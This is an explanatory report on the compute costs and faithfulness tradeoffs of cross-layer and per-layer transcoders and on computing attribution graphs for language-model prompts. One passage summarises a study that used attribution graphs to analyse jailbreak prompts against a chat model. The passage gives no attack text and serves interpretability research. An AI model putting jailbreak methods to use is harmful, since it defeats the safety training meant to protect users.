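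Even at this scale, McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 256,000 and 512,000 features. They varied the number of active features, trained versions with and without skip connections, and made further versions for the chat models. The 110 petabytes and the trillion weights are totals for the whole suite, which is mostly single-layer networks, so they are a poor guide to the compute used for the CLTs.

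For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, the only multi-layer networks in the release are crosscoders that cover four layers each, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The likely reason is compute, since McDougall and colleagues say multi-layer models take much more of it to train than single-layer ones, even with their sparse kernels. If 512,000 is the total number of features over all layers, the largest CLT for the 1B model has about 9 billion weights. The 27B model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so a CLT with the same number of features would have about 92 billion weights, and the 27B model probably needs more features because it is larger.

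### An open CLT for a larger model

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues released the ByteDance CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 94 billion weights and which anyone can download. The formula gives about 84 billion weights for the Fellows' CLT for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, so the ByteDance release shows that a CLT of about that size is feasible.

Training it on 3.2 billion tokens takes $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs by the dense formula, or about 1,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The timing test suggests a higher figure. At 0.355 seconds per 8,192 tokens, the run would last 39 hours, or about 4,900 GPU-hours if all 128 GPUs worked on the same tokens at each step. Under the same assumption, the slower method that Zhuo and colleagues started from would have needed 14,200 GPU-hours. Both totals would be several times lower if the GPUs instead worked in separate groups on different tokens.

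Hanna and colleagues have tested their attribution-graph library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so it can already handle larger models than those with open CLTs in the table.

### Costs that nobody has published

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published the chip-hours used to train its CLTs. Anthropic has also not said how much storage its runs needed. Every figure for the compute used to train the Haiku CLT is therefore based on guesses about the model's shape and about efficiency.

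The compute used for tuning and failed runs is also missing, and it may be large. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues had to raise the sparsity penalty as the CLTs grew to keep the number of active features from rising, so they could not reuse a small CLT's penalty unchanged on a larger one.

Studies of single-layer transcoders give some idea of how much compute goes to experimentation compared with training the full set. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on H200s, which have the arithmetic speed of an H100 but more memory. Training runs and sweeps on a single layer of the same model took about 300 hours, and sweeps with JumpReLU took another 225 to 350, so experimentation took around four times as long as training the full set. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports roughly 800 hours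 of transcoder training, including debugging, on B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip.

Repeating runs to check that a result is stable also increases the compute needed. Kaneko and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds. By the dense formula, training one CLT for each of their eight models takes about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs in total, and training five for each takes $2.5 \times 10^{21}$. This is more than six times Anthropic's estimate for a single CLT on Gemma 2 2B, even though every baseline has fewer than a million features.

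### Studies that covered only some layers

Teams with little hardware often leave out part of the model, and this can affect what they find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used PLTs to compare graphs from the chat version of Llama 2 7B for harmless prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. They had two V100s, an older Nvidia chip, with 32 GB of memory each. Because memory was limited, they built their main graphs from only the first six of the model's 32 layers.

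Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Wagle and colleagues took four measures from the graphs, and only the amount by which the strongest paths changed between the harmless prompt and the attack correlated significantly with success (r = 0.46, p = 0.01). They later trained PLTs for all 32 layers and repeated the analysis with the first 16. The correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p = 0.26), and two of the other measures changed sign.

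Wagle and colleagues attribute the drop to poor transcoders in layer 3 and layers 5 to 10. But layer 3 was already in the first analysis, and its PLT reproduced only 21% of the variation. The original correlation could also have been due to chance, since there were only four successful attacks. Whatever the reason, the paper's main result depends on which layers the team had enough memory to include.

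The training needed little arithmetic, so that was not the obstacle. Each PLT had 4,096 features, no more than the width of the model, and was trained for 15,000 steps with a batch size of 256. If the batch size is counted in tokens, training all 32 PLTs takes about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, which one H100 running at half of peak speed could do in less than a minute.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on two of the eight layers of a model that predicts human chess moves. They cite limited compute and early checks suggesting that these layers were the easiest to interpret. A two-layer CLT has 2 encoder and 3 decoder matrices. Covering all eight layers would take 8 encoder and 36 decoder matrices, with nearly nine times as many weights.

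A CLT covering all eight layers would still be small in absolute terms. With 8,192 features per layer and a width of 1,024, it would have about 370 million weights, and training it on a billion tokens would take little more than one H100-hour at half of peak speed. Monroe and colleagues trained the chess model itself on eight A100s for about a week. The two-layer CLT was enough to find features for tactics such as forks and pins, but it cannot be used to trace a predicted move back to the board because it leaves six of the eight MLPs unexplained.

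## What a cross-layer transcoder gives for its extra cost

A CLT for Gemma 2 2B has about seven times as many weights as a set of PLTs with the same number of features, so comparing them at equal feature counts favours the CLT. To test whether the cross-layer decoders are worth the extra resources, researchers have to give the PLTs the same resources, through more features or more training tokens.

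The table shows three sets of PLTs to compare with the CLT in Anthropic's estimate for this model (2 million features, a billion tokens and 210 H100-hours).

| What is equal | PLT features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features and tokens | 2 million | 1 billion | 29 |
| Number of weights and tokens | 14.5 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Compute, and tokens per feature | 5.4 million | 2.7 billion | 210 |

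These figures assume dense arithmetic. With ideal sparse kernels, a CLT and a set of PLTs with the same number of features would need similar amounts of arithmetic, but the CLT would still need seven times as much memory.

### Anthropic's comparison

Most of Ameisen and colleagues' published results compare CLTs and PLTs with equal numbers of features. For their 18-layer research model, the formula implies that a CLT is five times as large as PLTs with the same number of features. The CLTs did better on every measure of the transcoders themselves: how often the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original model's, how accurately it reproduced the MLP outputs, and how interpretable the features were as rated by another language model.

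The best CLT had 10 million features, a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and an average of 88 active features per token, summed over layers. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of the selected prompts, a figure that Barez and colleagues still give in their November 2026 review.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the attribution graphs on average path length and completeness. Path length is the number of edges between an input token and the output, and the average gives more weight to more influential paths. Completeness is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The figures below come from individual example graphs, with one prompt used for path length and another for the two scores.

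| Measure | CLT, 10 million features | PLTs, 10 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

On average across many prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than any other change, including adding features.

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the two graphs lose about the same share of influence to errors at each step. Nearly all of the CLT's advantage in replacement score seems to come from its shorter paths. As a rough calculation, if 80% of the influence survives each step, the CLT's path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ of it. At 78% per step, the other graph's path of 3.7 steps keeps 0.40. Both results are close to the actual replacement scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt.

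A CLT shortens the paths in an attribution graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces them all with layer 1 features that write directly to later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read. It also removes the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain and stops the researcher from tracing further back.

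But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph leaves this out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the CLT misrepresents the mechanism.

With equal training compute, they found that CLTs did better than PLTs on some metrics and about as well on others, even without sparse kernels. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature takes. They conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and probably more so. They also expect that a group that finds PLTs easier to implement could get interesting results with them.

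### Tests by other groups

In the GPT-2 test by Lindsey and colleagues, the PLTs had four times as many features as the CLTs, so the two had nearly equal numbers of weights and dense training compute.

At the same number of active features, the CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores than the PLTs up to a few hundred active features per token, the range that matters most for readable graphs. Lindsey and colleagues describe the PLTs as worse, but not dramatically so. They repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B, and CLTs again scored higher.

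This is the best evidence that the extra decoders are a good use of weights, but training lasted only 100 million tokens, and longer training might have helped the PLTs more than the CLTs. With 200 active features per token, summed over layers, the average CLT feature would be active about 51,000 times during training and the average PLT feature only about 13,000 times. In Draye and colleagues' published CLT run for GPT-2, the average was about 85,000. However, the PLTs' larger encoders would take about four times as much arithmetic with sparse kernels, so a comparison at equal sparse compute would favour the CLTs.

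McDougall and colleagues compared CLT graphs with single-layer transcoder graphs for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". They ranked the features in each graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. The CLT graphs needed fewer features for every share. This agrees with Anthropic's finding, but one prompt can't show how large the benefit usually is.

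Results on image models are less favourable to CLTs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) tested both designs at the same sparsity on ViT-B/32, an image classifier that divides images into patches. When the transcoders replaced the MLPs only for the token that summarises the whole image, the CLTs classified images as accurately as the PLTs or slightly better. When they replaced the MLPs for all tokens, the two designs performed about equally well. Both got much worse when they replaced every layer. The paper still continues with CLTs because only they show directly what each feature contributes to later layers.

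### Skip connections

A skip connection is a much cheaper way to get some of the effect of cross-layer decoders. In a PLT, it adds one term to the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ has $d^2$ weights. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, that comes to about 138 million weights, or 1.5% of the weights in a set of PLTs with 2 million features.

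Suppose a feature at layer 3 writes a vector to the residual stream. At layer 4, the skip matrix reads that vector and writes a transformed copy, and the same happens at each later layer. The feature therefore affects the predicted output of later MLPs, as a CLT feature does, without its own decoder vectors for them. But all features have to share the same transformation.

The effect of skip connections differs between models. In the GPT-2 test, they reduced the PLTs' reconstruction error but did not significantly improve their replacement scores. On Llama 3.2 1B, they helped overall, but less than a CLT did. McDougall and colleagues found that on Gemma 3, skip connections helped both single-layer transcoders and CLTs, lowering reconstruction error and reducing the number of features needed to account for the same influence.

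Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. The skip matrix reads the whole residual stream, including the parts that earlier transcoders failed to reproduce. Everything the matrix predicts correctly reduces reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from features counts toward the replacement score. This explains how the two measures can disagree, but not why skip connections raised the replacement score on Llama and not on GPT-2.

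Part of the reason may be that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 have gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input together, while GPT-2 has the older, simpler kind. A team training PLTs for a recent model has good reason to try skip connections, since they add so little compute.

PLTs with skip connections don't do as well as CLTs, and Lindsey and colleagues list the reason as an open question. One hypothesis for why CLTs work is that an MLP is partly linear and cross-layer decoders mainly capture how a feature's vector passes through these linear parts. If that were the whole explanation, adding skip connections to PLTs should close the gap.

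### The risk of skipping real steps

The shorter paths help only if the steps they remove were redundant. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that CLT training also encourages the removal of real steps. According to the paper, a CLT can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the correct outputs, but the graph then shows the wrong mechanism.

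The researchers demonstrated this on a toy model whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second MLP has one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only when the values in each pair differ. The model therefore needs two steps, and it can't compute the answer if that neuron is removed.

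The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced every output perfectly. The PLTs found the two steps. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used only features at the first layer, and these wrote the outputs of both MLPs directly from the inputs. Four of its features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, so the CLT had become a lookup table, and a graph made with it would show no intermediate step.

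The sparsity penalty helps explain this. In Anthropic's version, the penalty for a feature depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, and its activity and the constant $c$ are both 1, the concatenated vector has length 2 and the penalty is $\lambda \tanh(2) = 0.96\lambda$. Four separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total penalty of $4\lambda\tanh(1) = 3.05\lambda$. Training therefore favours a single early feature over several later ones when they reproduce the outputs equally well. TopK creates this incentive more simply, because it limits the number of active features but not the number of decoder vectors each feature has.

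A CLT can easily memorise all 16 inputs of a toy model, but a language model receives far too many different inputs for this, so its CLT may have to keep more of the intermediate steps. The researchers therefore looked for signs that CLTs also skip steps in real models.

In a CLT trained on GPT-2 with 10,000 features per layer, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs with the same number of features per layer had similar numbers active in every layer. In CLT graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers. In the PLT graphs, it was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

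The most detailed example uses a sentence from the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The PLT graph includes features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another verb in the same form. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead. This also worked on a licence they had made up, so the features are not specific to the memorised text. They found no equivalent features in the CLT graph, which mostly links the output to features for individual tokens in the first two layers. A reader would conclude from the PLT graph that the model combines general grammar with memory, but would see only memory in the CLT graph.

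This example is persuasive evidence that the CLT missed something the model can use. It is weaker evidence about CLTs in general, because nobody knows the model's mechanism and the PLTs could have introduced steps that aren't in the model. Also, the CLT and the PLTs for Gemma 2 2B were trained by different teams, so part of the difference may come from the training methods.

ByteDance's CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, however, has most of its active features in the middle layers, so CLTs do not always concentrate them in the first layers. In the Dallas example, Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept the intermediate Texas step, and experiments on Haiku itself confirmed it. Such experiments are the usual way to catch a misleading graph, but they work best for checking steps that the graph shows. A researcher is unlikely to test for a step that is missing from it.

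Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check of whether the local replacement model's mechanisms match the original model's by changing features in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs had better reconstruction and replacement scores, but they did no better on this check, and there were signs that they did slightly worse.

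*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on their cross-layer decoders were less similar to any single neuron in the model. The correlation was between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the layer and model. The paper takes this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's real computation. But a feature that the model really does spread over several layers would also be unlike any single neuron, so the correlation fits both explanations.

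By this argument, part of the CLTs' advantage on replacement scores and influence curves could be an artifact, because both measures improve when paths get shorter, whether or not the removed steps were real. The objection applies less to next-token agreement and reconstruction error. CLTs beat PLTs on both with the same number of features, but the CLTs in that comparison had more weights.

One proposed remedy is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers is penalised four times as much as writing to one. In an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen 3, this hardly changed how active features were spread over the layers. Another is to limit how many layers ahead a feature can write. This would also reduce the number of weights, but it would prevent a feature at the start of the model from writing directly to the end.

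### Using the model's own neurons

The alternative that needs the least compute is to make graphs from the model's MLP neurons, which need no training. Ameisen and colleagues included this in their comparison, setting every neuron below a threshold to zero and treating the rest as features. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction and interpretability.

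Transluce, an independent research lab, has since shown that neurons can work well when researchers trace them differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small group of components that is enough to produce a behaviour. The behaviour here was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". The researchers tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and checking whether the model still preferred the correct verb.

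Arora and colleagues' result depended on two changes. Earlier work had compared learned features with the numbers in the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Using the activity of the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, took ten backward passes in their setup and gave noisy results. Their method takes one backward pass through a version of the model with the attention patterns, normalization denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinear function frozen, much as in a local replacement model.

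With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and the circuits were as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues repeated the study of cities, states and capitals on the chat version of the model. They found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing the activity of those neurons.

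These results don't show that neurons are as good as a CLT, because the numerical comparison was with sparse autoencoders and subject-verb agreement is a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues used a harder test, in which the chosen neurons had to replace the MLPs on general text. A small group of neurons may be enough to explain one behaviour even if no small group can replace an MLP in general.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* helps explain why neurons do so well. It examined 13 open PLTs and found many features that nearly copy a neuron, with encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match those of the same neuron. In late layers, these features made up 58% of all feature activity in the 1B Gemma model and 83% in the 27B model. They are rarer in early layers, where transcoders differ more from the neurons.

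The other features were less reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of PLTs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and the two PLTs in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. About 9,800 features appeared in both runs when the dictionary had 32,000 features, and 22,000 did when it had a million. Making the dictionary 32 times as large thus only slightly more than doubled the number of reproducible features. For comparison, the layer's neurons already provide 20,480 candidate features if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

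This suggests that some of the compute used to train a PLT goes into rediscovering neurons. Initializing the encoder vectors to the neurons' directions made training converge faster and left fewer dead features. This is an easy way to save compute when training PLTs, but the paper did not test it on CLTs.

The paper also tested replacing the MLPs with only their most active neurons, which worked badly without training. Adding one trained matrix per layer to correct the neurons' output brought the model's predicted probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the neurons still reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. For Gemma 2 2B, these matrices would have 138 million weights, compared with 67 billion for the CLT. Training them requires running the language model forwards and backwards, which takes roughly 16 billion FLOPs per token, or 4% of the compute for dense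 CLT training.

A replacement model that predicts better doesn't always give better graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues adjusted a set of PLTs for GPT-2 so that the replacement model's probabilities matched the original's more closely, the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Prediction quality and graph quality also differed for the neuron graphs. At 10 to 100 active units per token, their replacement scores were lower than those of Google DeepMind's transcoders but not lower than those of the TopK transcoders in the test.

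Neurons are also harder to interpret. At their highest activity they were about as easy to label as transcoder features, but over their full range they responded to more unrelated things. They are particularly poor at representing specific phrases. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles a rare name or fixed expression would probably need a transcoder. For a common behaviour that depends on the later layers, it makes sense to try neurons first, even though each graph takes more compute because more units are active.

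### Other replacements for the MLP

Some alternatives still require training but change what the trained units do. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, July 2025) proposed replacing each MLP with many small linear maps, with only a few active on any token. A transcoder feature can only scale one fixed vector, while a linear map can write different vectors for different inputs. A single map could therefore in principle handle a family of related cases that would take a transcoder many features.

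The proposal was a preliminary update with incomplete results. The multi-organisation study, published a month later, noted that nobody had yet reproduced the method on open models, and listed how it compares with transcoders as an open question. It is too early to say whether the method would reduce the compute needed for a graph.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* avoids the need for a replacement model by training language models whose weights are mostly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and the researchers could trace simple tasks through small, readable circuits. The sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. This approach also can't explain an existing model, because it requires training a new one from scratch.

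## Computing the attribution graph of one prompt

By a simple estimate, an H100 takes about a second to compute the attribution graph of a 20-token prompt on Gemma 2 2B, and about 41 minutes for a 1,000-token prompt. The longer prompt has 50 times as many tokens but takes 2,500 times as much compute, because it has more active features to trace and each trace covers more tokens.

### The algorithm

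Ameisen and colleagues compute the graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators.
2. Run the CLT on the recorded stream to find the active features at every token. Subtract its predictions from the real MLP outputs to get the errors.
3. Choose a target, which is either an active feature or a likely output. Place its encoder vector at the target's layer and token. For an output, use the direction that raises its logit.
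4. Run a backward pass from that point, with the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs frozen. This produces a vector of length $d$ for every earlier layer and every token up to the target's own. The vector shows how strongly anything written at that place would affect the target.
5. Multiply each of these vectors by what the sources wrote there. This gives all the target's incoming edges at once. Then go back to step 3 for the next target.

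Error nodes and input tokens have no incoming edges, so they need no backward pass. Output tokens need few passes, because circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, traces at most ten of them, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. Nearly all the passes are therefore for features. Draye and colleagues' library uses circuit-tracer to compute its graphs, so the algorithm is the same.

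### The edge formula

Suppose a source feature $s$ is active at layer $\ell_s$ and token $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and token $c_t$. The edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The edge is the source's activity $a_s$ times the match between what the source writes and what the target reads, summed over all the layers the source writes to before the target. The Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from where the source writes in the stream to where the target reads. The backward pass produces the product of $J$ and the target's encoder vector at token $c_s$ and layer $\ell$, so the program never has to compute $J$ itself. With a PLT, the sum has a single term because the source writes to only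 one layer.

In a small example, the stream has two numbers, and the target at token 7 has the encoder vector (1, 2). One attention head copies half of what it reads at token 3 to token 7 and changes nothing else. The backward pass therefore halves the encoder vector, which gives (0.5, 1) at token 3. If a source there has an activity of 3 and a decoder vector of (0.4, 0.1), the match is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, and the edge is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

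In a real model, a vector can take many routes from source to target. At each layer it either stays in the residual stream of its current token or moves to another token through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and a fixed attention weight. The backward pass sums the contributions of all these routes without computing each one separately.

A target's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold, so a programmer can check an implementation by comparing the sum with that input.

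### Compared with switching features off

Older methods measured a feature's importance by intervening on it. In the version Hanna and colleagues describe, researchers set one active feature to zero, rerun the model and record how the output changes. With $n$ active features this takes $n$ forward passes, about as many passes as an attribution graph needs. Each forward pass gives one feature's total effect on the output through all routes, while each backward pass for an attribution graph gives the direct effect of each source on one target.

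Finding individual edges by intervention takes many more runs. A 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token has 4,700 active features. A feature can only affect features in later layers and at the same or later tokens, so roughly a quarter of all ordered pairs, about 5.5 million, are possible edges.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study that locates facts in attribution graphs, reports running 154,345 patches (interventions that overwrite an internal value and record the effect) in 10.3 hours on one Nvidia A6000, or about 0.24 seconds each. At that speed, switching off each of the 4,700 features once would take 19 minutes, and testing 5.5 million edges one by one would take about 15 days. A faster GPU, such as an H100, or better code could shorten each test but would not reduce the number of tests.

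Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible patch between two prompts with only two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the model's response is proportional to the size of the change, which is often wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects some of the resulting error. On Pythia-2.8B, a model about the size of Gemma 2 2B, the basic method took 3.1 seconds per prompt on an Nvidia L40S, and the corrected one took 8.9 seconds.

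Attribution graphs don't need this correction, because the local replacement model is linear between features and the edges are exact for it.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also uses transcoders, but isolates the important part of the graph in a single backward pass. For the 4,700-feature prompt, that is thousands of times fewer passes. However, the pass starts from one quantity, such as a logit. It can show which features matter for that output, but unlike a full attribution graph, it doesn't separate the inputs of each intermediate feature.

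In the frozen model, one forward pass per source would give the same edges as one backward pass per target. Backward passes let researchers start from the output and trace only the features that influence it most, which gives a partial graph with less compute.

### The cost formula

Ameisen and colleagues say that the compute needed for a graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and that backward passes use most of it. If $k$ features are active per token, summed over layers, a prompt of $T$ tokens has $kT$ active features and so needs about $kT$ backward passes.

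In a model with $P$ parameters, each pass takes about $2PT$ FLOPs, half as much as a backward pass in training, because the program needs no gradients for the weights. The total is

$$C \approx kT \times 2PT = 2PkT^2$$

The compute needed for an attribution graph grows linearly with the number of active features if the prompt length is fixed. Adding tokens increases both the number of active features and the length of each pass, so compute grows with the square of the prompt length.

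The next table applies this to a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the size of Gemma 2 2B. It uses 235 active features per token, the figure from Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the times are estimates for one H100 running at half its peak speed, or about $4.95 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second.

| Prompt length | Backward passes | FLOPs by the formula | Time by the formula | Time if passes skip the MLPs |
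|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 4,700 | $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ | 1 second | 0.07 seconds |
| 64 tokens | 15,000 | $5.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 10 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 41 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 100,000 tokens | 23.5 million | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 6,900 hours | 15,000 hours |

The last row is for a hypothetical model of the same size, because Gemma 2 2B accepts at most 8,192 tokens.

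The formula leaves out the initial run of the model and the CLT's encoder. With 2 million features, these take about 14 billion FLOPs per token, which is less than 0.1% of the total even for the 20-token prompt.

### Where the formula is too high or too low

The formula assumes that every pass goes through the whole model at every token. But a pass only has to cover the layers below its target and the tokens up to the target's own. If targets are spread evenly across layers and tokens, a program that skips the rest covers half the layers and half the tokens on average, so the formula's estimate is up to four times too high.

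Skipping the MLPs in the backward pass saves more. The features already describe what the MLPs did, so the edge definition freezes the MLP outputs. The attention patterns are frozen too, so the pass doesn't need the weights that compute them. Of the 2.6 billion parameters in Gemma 2 2B, about 1.7 billion are in the MLPs and 0.6 billion in the embedding matrix. Attention has about 370 million, and only half of these carry information between tokens. A backward pass therefore needs about 184 million weights, or 7% of the model.

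The last column of the table uses this smaller number and includes two costs that the formula omits. One is multiplying the backward vectors by the sources' decoder vectors, which adds only about 15 million FLOPs per token to each pass. The other is moving vectors between tokens with the frozen attention patterns, which adds about $2LhT$ FLOPs per token to each pass, where $L$ is the number of layers and $h$ is the combined width of a layer's attention heads (2,048 in Gemma 2 2B).

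For short prompts, this attention work is tiny. At about 3,500 tokens it equals the work on the 184 million weights, and at 100,000 tokens it is twice the simple formula's estimate for the entire pass. The total then grows with the cube of the prompt length, so in the bottom row the time in the last column is longer than the formula gives. Skipping later tokens and layers would reduce these times too.

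For prompts of up to about a thousand tokens, $2PkT^2$ is best treated as an upper estimate of the arithmetic. Running times can still be longer than those calculated from it, because programs rarely sustain half of a chip's peak speed on this kind of work.

### Tracing many targets at once

Tracing one target at a time leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused on short prompts, because each pass reads every weight from memory but applies it to only 20 tokens. An H100 takes about 1.6 milliseconds to read 2.6 billion weights at 2 bytes each, so 4,700 separate passes through the full model would take at least 7 seconds, compared with one second for the arithmetic.

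Batching the targets avoids reading the weights separately for each one. The program makes many copies of the stream, places a different target's encoder vector in each, and runs them backwards together. This works because all the targets share the same frozen attention patterns and denominators. The circuit-tracer documentation gives a default batch size of 256 targets, so the 4,700 passes fit in 19 batches and reading the weights takes only about 30 milliseconds in total.

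Smaller batches also work well. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, traced 64 targets at a time on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. With a 20-token prompt, each weight is then used for 1,280 token positions per batch. This is well above the roughly 300 needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, so larger batches mainly take more GPU memory.

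Researchers can also batch several prompts. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically describes graphs made from MLP neurons, processes four prompts at a time on each GPU. It also reuses one record of the forward computation for every layer. With these changes, tracing 10,000 arithmetic prompts on Llama 3.1 8B took about six hours on four GPUs, or under nine GPU-seconds per prompt.

### Depth, width and sparsity

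The compute needed for a graph depends on the model's size through $P$, which is roughly $12Ld^2$ for a model with $L$ layers and width $d$. At a fixed number of active features per token, this compute therefore grows linearly with depth and quadratically with width. The compute needed to train a CLT with a fixed number of features grows only linearly with width, so widening the model increases graph compute faster than training compute.

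Depth can also raise the number of active features. If $k$ is fixed per layer, a model with twice as many layers has twice as many features to trace, and each pass goes through twice as many layers. For the hypothetical 80-layer model with 64 billion parameters, the simple formula gives about 17 hours for a 1,000-token graph if 235 features are active per token, and 52 hours if that number grows in proportion to the layers, to about 720.

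The total number of features in the CLT doesn't appear in the formula. Producing a graph with a CLT that has ten times as many features takes nearly the same amount of compute, provided the same number are active. The encoder needs more compute, but it runs only once per prompt.

Halving $k$ halves the number of passes, but a CLT with fewer active features usually reproduces the MLPs less accurately, so more of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for a few hundred active features at most, because early tests suggested that this gave readable graphs.

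Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the CLT should not be too sparse. For a final graph of a given size, they got the best replacement scores by training the CLT with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest. For a final graph with 30 features per token, the CLT should have 150 to 300 active per token. Computing the full graph before pruning therefore takes 5 to 10 times as many passes as the pruned graph has features.

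The choice between a CLT and PLTs also affects $k$. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained PLTs on Gemma 3 4B, which reads images as well as text. These PLTs activate 48 features in each of 34 layers, or 1,632 per token, seven times as many as Anthropic's CLT for Haiku. The team often saw near-duplicates of the same visual feature and suggests that cross-layer features might help.

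By the formula, a CLT that removed most of these duplicates would cut the compute for each graph several-fold. If a team made enough graphs, the savings would offset some of the extra compute needed to train the CLT. The comparison with Haiku is only suggestive, though, because the models and the data differ, and researchers can train PLTs to be sparser.

### Measured running times

Few papers report how long it takes to compute a graph, and most of the published times include other work. These times suggest that the formula gives the right order of magnitude for short text prompts on a fast system, but that some graphs take far longer.

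When Neuronpedia added graphs for Gemma 2 2B in June 2025, Lin (2025) wrote in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that a graph appears a few seconds after the user submits a prompt. By the formula, tracing 7,500 features, circuit-tracer's default maximum, would take 1.6 seconds for a 20-token prompt. This is only a rough check because Lin doesn't give the hardware or the prompt length.

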